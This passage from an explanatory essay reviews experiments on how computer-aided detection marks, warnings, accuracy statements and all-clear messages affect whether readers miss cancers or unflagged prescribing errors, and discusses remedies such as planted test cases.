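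An ordinary mark looks the same whether the system calculates a high or low probability of a target. A graded mark also shows that probability, so a reader can dismiss the weak marks quickly and should have more time for the rest of the image. One of Sabo and Sarno's groups saw circles with a probability attached, and another saw plain circles. On average, these two groups had a 39 percent higher hit rate than the other groups and finished 16.6 seconds sooner.

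These results are good evidence for marks but not for grading, because the summary combines the two groups. The summary also does not separate marked targets from unmarked ones, so a large gain on marked Ts could hide a loss on the others. A fourth group saw a rating of the whole display, with no location, and did no better than students who saw no marks. This suggests the marks helped mainly by showing where to look, which can also draw attention away from everything else.

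*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes another kind of graded mark, which grew with the estimated likelihood of cancer. The researchers set the system to detect about 85 percent of masses and 98 percent of calcifications (tiny deposits of calcium). At those settings, it made 2.5 false marks for every set of four films. For 1,000 women, eight of them with cancer, that would be 2,500 false marks, or more than 300 for each cancer, so readers would benefit greatly from a quick way to dismiss the weakest marks.

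A lower threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked but produces more false marks. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, notes that manufacturers can tune a system to very high sensitivity by lowering the threshold. A single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how far to trust the absence of a mark, because detection varies with how the cancer appears. The review reports that CAD detects 98 to 99 percent of cancers that appear as calcifications, but only 75 to 89 percent of those with other features, and in some cases as few as 50 percent.

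Calcifications account for 15 to 20 percent of the cancers that screening detects. Of 100 cancers that screening detects, CAD would therefore miss fewer than one with calcifications and about 9 to 21 of the others. A reader can reasonably take strong reassurance when CAD marks no calcifications, but not when it marks no mass.

More marks can also lead to more misses overall. Suppose a system marks 80 percent of cancers, and readers miss 5 percent of the marked ones and 40 percent of the rest, or 12 percent in total. Lowering the threshold raises the share marked to 90 percent, but the additional false marks make readers dismiss more correct marks and search less elsewhere. They now miss 8 percent of marked cancers and 60 percent of unmarked ones, which raises the total to 13.2 percent. These figures are invented, but Zheng and colleagues found that less accurate marks made radiologists miss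 more lesions in unmarked areas. Raising the threshold does not always help either. After the Baltimore hospital cut its alerts, staff paid no more attention to those about duplicates and allergies.

### Warning people that the system makes mistakes

People who know that marks can be wrong might search more of the image. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) tested two warnings, each against a message that praised the system. The milder warning said that the boxes were likely to make people miss a cancer if they used them incorrectly. Half of the 40 participants received this warning, and it had no detectable effect.

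The strong warning said that the boxes were often incorrect and told people to ignore them. When half of the images contained a cancer, people who read this warning missed fewer cancers when the box was misplaced than people who were told that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. They also raised fewer false alarms on healthy images with a box. Correct boxes helped both groups about equally. But the evidence for fewer misses is weak (p = 0.04), and in an experiment where only a tenth of the images contained a cancer, the warning reduced only false alarms.

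Neither experiment with the strong warning found a significant effect on cancers with no box. An instruction to ignore the boxes can make little difference when there is no box. The warning also did not appear to make people search for longer. In the experiment where half of the images contained a cancer, people who had the warning spent an average of 1.6 seconds on each image, and the others spent 1.7 seconds.

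Each group read a message that pushed it in one direction, so part of the difference between the groups may have come from the praise. Measuring that part would require a group with neutral instructions. The strong warning would also make little sense as hospital policy, because the hospital would be paying for a system while telling its staff not to use it.

### Why stating the accuracy had the opposite effect

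A hospital could instead tell staff how accurate the system is. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) tested this online with about 640 people. Each person read 200 mammograms, 12 of which showed a cancer. Three versions of the system correctly boxed 33, 67 or 83 percent of the cancers. For each version, the researchers gave this figure to one group and withheld it from another. A seventh group read the mammograms without the system.

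Knowing the figure did not change how many cancers people missed. It led to more false alarms with the two less accurate systems but made no difference with the most accurate one. Overall, people who knew the figure were slightly worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

The figure is the share of cancers that get a correct box. A reader also needs to know how often a box is correct and how often an image without a box contains a cancer. Both follow from the number of images of each kind.

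| Correctly boxed cancers (the figure people received) | Chance that a box is right | Chance of cancer when there is no box |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 7% (4 of 55) | 2.8% (4 of 145) |
| 67% | 14% (8 of 57) | 1.4% (2 of 143) |
| 83% | 17% (10 of 58) | 0.7% (1 of 142) |

Someone who reads that the box "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time" could easily conclude that 83 percent of boxes are right, when only 17 percent are. This mistake would make people accept too many boxes. But it should have caused the most false alarms with the most accurate system, and the researchers found no increase in false alarms with that system.

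A different explanation fits the pattern better. People given a figure of 33 or 67 percent know that many cancers have no correct box, so they may stop treating the absence of a box as reassuring and report more of the doubtful areas they see. The groups given these two figures did not differ significantly from people with no system on any measure, which supports this explanation. Kunar, Montana and Watson also suggest that these groups may have made too little use of the system. If so, the information may have made people rely less on the absence of a box, but with no measurable benefit. However, each person saw only one to four cancers without a box, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

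The extra false alarms should be on images with a box if people misread the figure, and on images without one if they stopped trusting the absence of a box. The published analysis combines the two kinds of image, but the researchers have made their data available, so anyone could check where the increase occurred.

The 2023 and 2024 papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. When cancers were rare, neither kind of message changed how many cancers people missed. The papers disagree only about false alarms, which may be because the messages said different things. A warning that boxes are often wrong gives people a reason to doubt a box, while a statement that the system boxes a third of cancers gives them a reason to doubt an image with no box. The comparison groups also differed. Kunar and Watson's was told to use the boxes, which probably raised its false alarms, while those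 in the 2024 paper were not told what share of cancers the system boxes.

### Silence or an explicit all-clear

Some systems give one result for the whole image instead of marking a location on it. In the four experiments reported in *The message matters*, 152 students each read 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. A message beside the image flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the healthy images.

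| Message on flagged images | Message on all other images |
|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | None |
| "Cancer Likely" | None |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Students missed more cancers when every image carried a message, and the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider. They missed the fewest with the version that showed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others. False alarms did not differ between the versions.

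The all-clear and the blank space gave people the same information, since in both cases 10 of the 190 images without a cancer warning (about 5 percent) contained a cancer. Better evidence therefore can't justify the extra misses with the all-clear. They suggest that a written all-clear reassures people more than a blank space does, which is a reason for caution about green ticks such as those in Penda's clinics. A neutral message, perhaps "check finished", could also have let clinicians there know not to wait for a warning, without saying that all was well.

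Of the display changes in these experiments, leaving out the all-clear has the best evidence of reducing how often unflagged cancers are missed. However, a different group of students used each version, so differences between groups could have affected the results, and no group worked without a system. It is also hard to explain why students who saw "Cancer Likely" and no all-clear missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones.

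The messages did not indicate a location, so they could not draw attention to the wrong part of the breast. Students still missed more unflagged cancers than flagged ones in three of the four versions. Moving marks off the image may reduce distraction, but it does not stop people from relying on the system's output.

### Training, responsibility and reminders to check

Kunar recommends teaching mammogram readers about cognitive biases, the effect of rare targets and how easily people overlook the unexpected. Skitka's flight simulation suggests that such teaching may only partly help. Her lesson on the aid's errors made students better at rejecting wrong instructions, but neither the lesson nor the "Verify" label helped them notice events the aid did not flag.

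Advice to check the drug reference was not enough in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues either. Every student received the advice, so the experiment can't measure its effect.

A reminder that did not depend on a flag could draw doctors' attention to unflagged risks. For example, the software could pick 5 percent of the orders without alerts at random and ask the doctor to check the dose against the patient's kidney function. If one in 20 orders without alerts contained a dosing error, one in 20 prompts would concern a real error, a higher rate than many alerts achieve. But the prompts would cover only 5 percent of the errors in these orders. Any further benefit would have to come from doctors getting into the habit of checking, and they might instead learn to check only when prompted.

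Making people accountable for their own accuracy might motivate them to search more, since students in Skitka's study who felt they could hand responsibility to the aid tended to miss more events. The effect probably depends on what people are accountable for. If a hospital reviews only overridden alerts, Dr. Reyes is answerable for the warfarin interaction but not for the gabapentin dose, and he could respond by giving more time to alerts and less to the rest of the chart. Reviewing a random sample of all his orders would give him a reason to check both.

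### Planting test errors in real work

A hospital can also plant cases with a known error among real ones. This should make errors less rare, and so encourage people to keep searching. It also lets the hospital measure directly how many unflagged errors its staff miss, which it can't do from ordinary records. Kunar describes a study by Evans and colleagues that did this in breast screening, where trained readers missed the planted cancer 30 percent of the time.

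Planted cases are probably better for measuring attention than for raising it. If a programme finds six cancers in every 1,000 women and adds five planted cases, the share of mammograms with a cancer rises only from 0.6 to 1.1 percent. The large differences in misses in the laboratory came from much larger changes in the share of cases with a target, such as from 2 to 50 percent.

A programme could measure whether readers miss more cancers after a new system arrives, but it would take a long time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in misses from 30 to 40 percent, it would need about 360 planted cancers before the change and another 360 after it. At five planted cancers per 1,000 mammograms, each period would require about 70,000 mammograms. The planted cancers would also have to be ones the system does not mark, because detection of marked ones shows only whether readers respond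 to flags.

A hospital could add fictitious orders, like those in the Leapfrog test, to its pharmacists' queue, including some that, like Mrs. Hale's gabapentin, carry a risk the software does not screen for. Staff would spend time on these orders, and the hospital would have to make sure nobody dispensed the drugs.

### Listing what a system does not check

Participants in these experiments were never told which kinds of problem the system does not check for. Every target was of a type the system could flag, so the warnings and accuracy figures covered missed risks and wrong flags, but not risks outside the system's checks. A list of what the system does not check would address those risks directly. Dr. Reyes, for example, would learn from it that the software does not compare doses with kidney function.

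The closest comparison is *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, a set of six experiments in which 109 people looked for a faint shape while a camera tracked their eyes. The computer then showed them either the parts of the image they had looked at the least or the parts they had already looked at. Five of the experiments found no reliable benefit. The other did, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent targets, and they think it was probably due to chance.

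Details of the experiment with an apparent benefit suggest when a list of unscreened risks might also fail. The highlighted areas contained the target in only about 8 percent of the images that had one. People had usually looked near the target already, so reminding them of neglected areas did not address their mistake. A list of unscreened risks would help a doctor who had wrongly assumed that the software checks kidney doses, but not one who looks at 2,700 mg of gabapentin and fails to recognise that it is too much for this patient.

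The comparison is loose because the feedback was about people's own search, not a gap in a system's coverage. Unlike the feedback, a list of what the software leaves out also implies that the software takes care of everything else, so doctors might check less for interactions that it is supposed to catch but sometimes misses. A fair test would therefore give the list to half of the participants and plant both errors that the software never checks for and errors that it checks for but misses.
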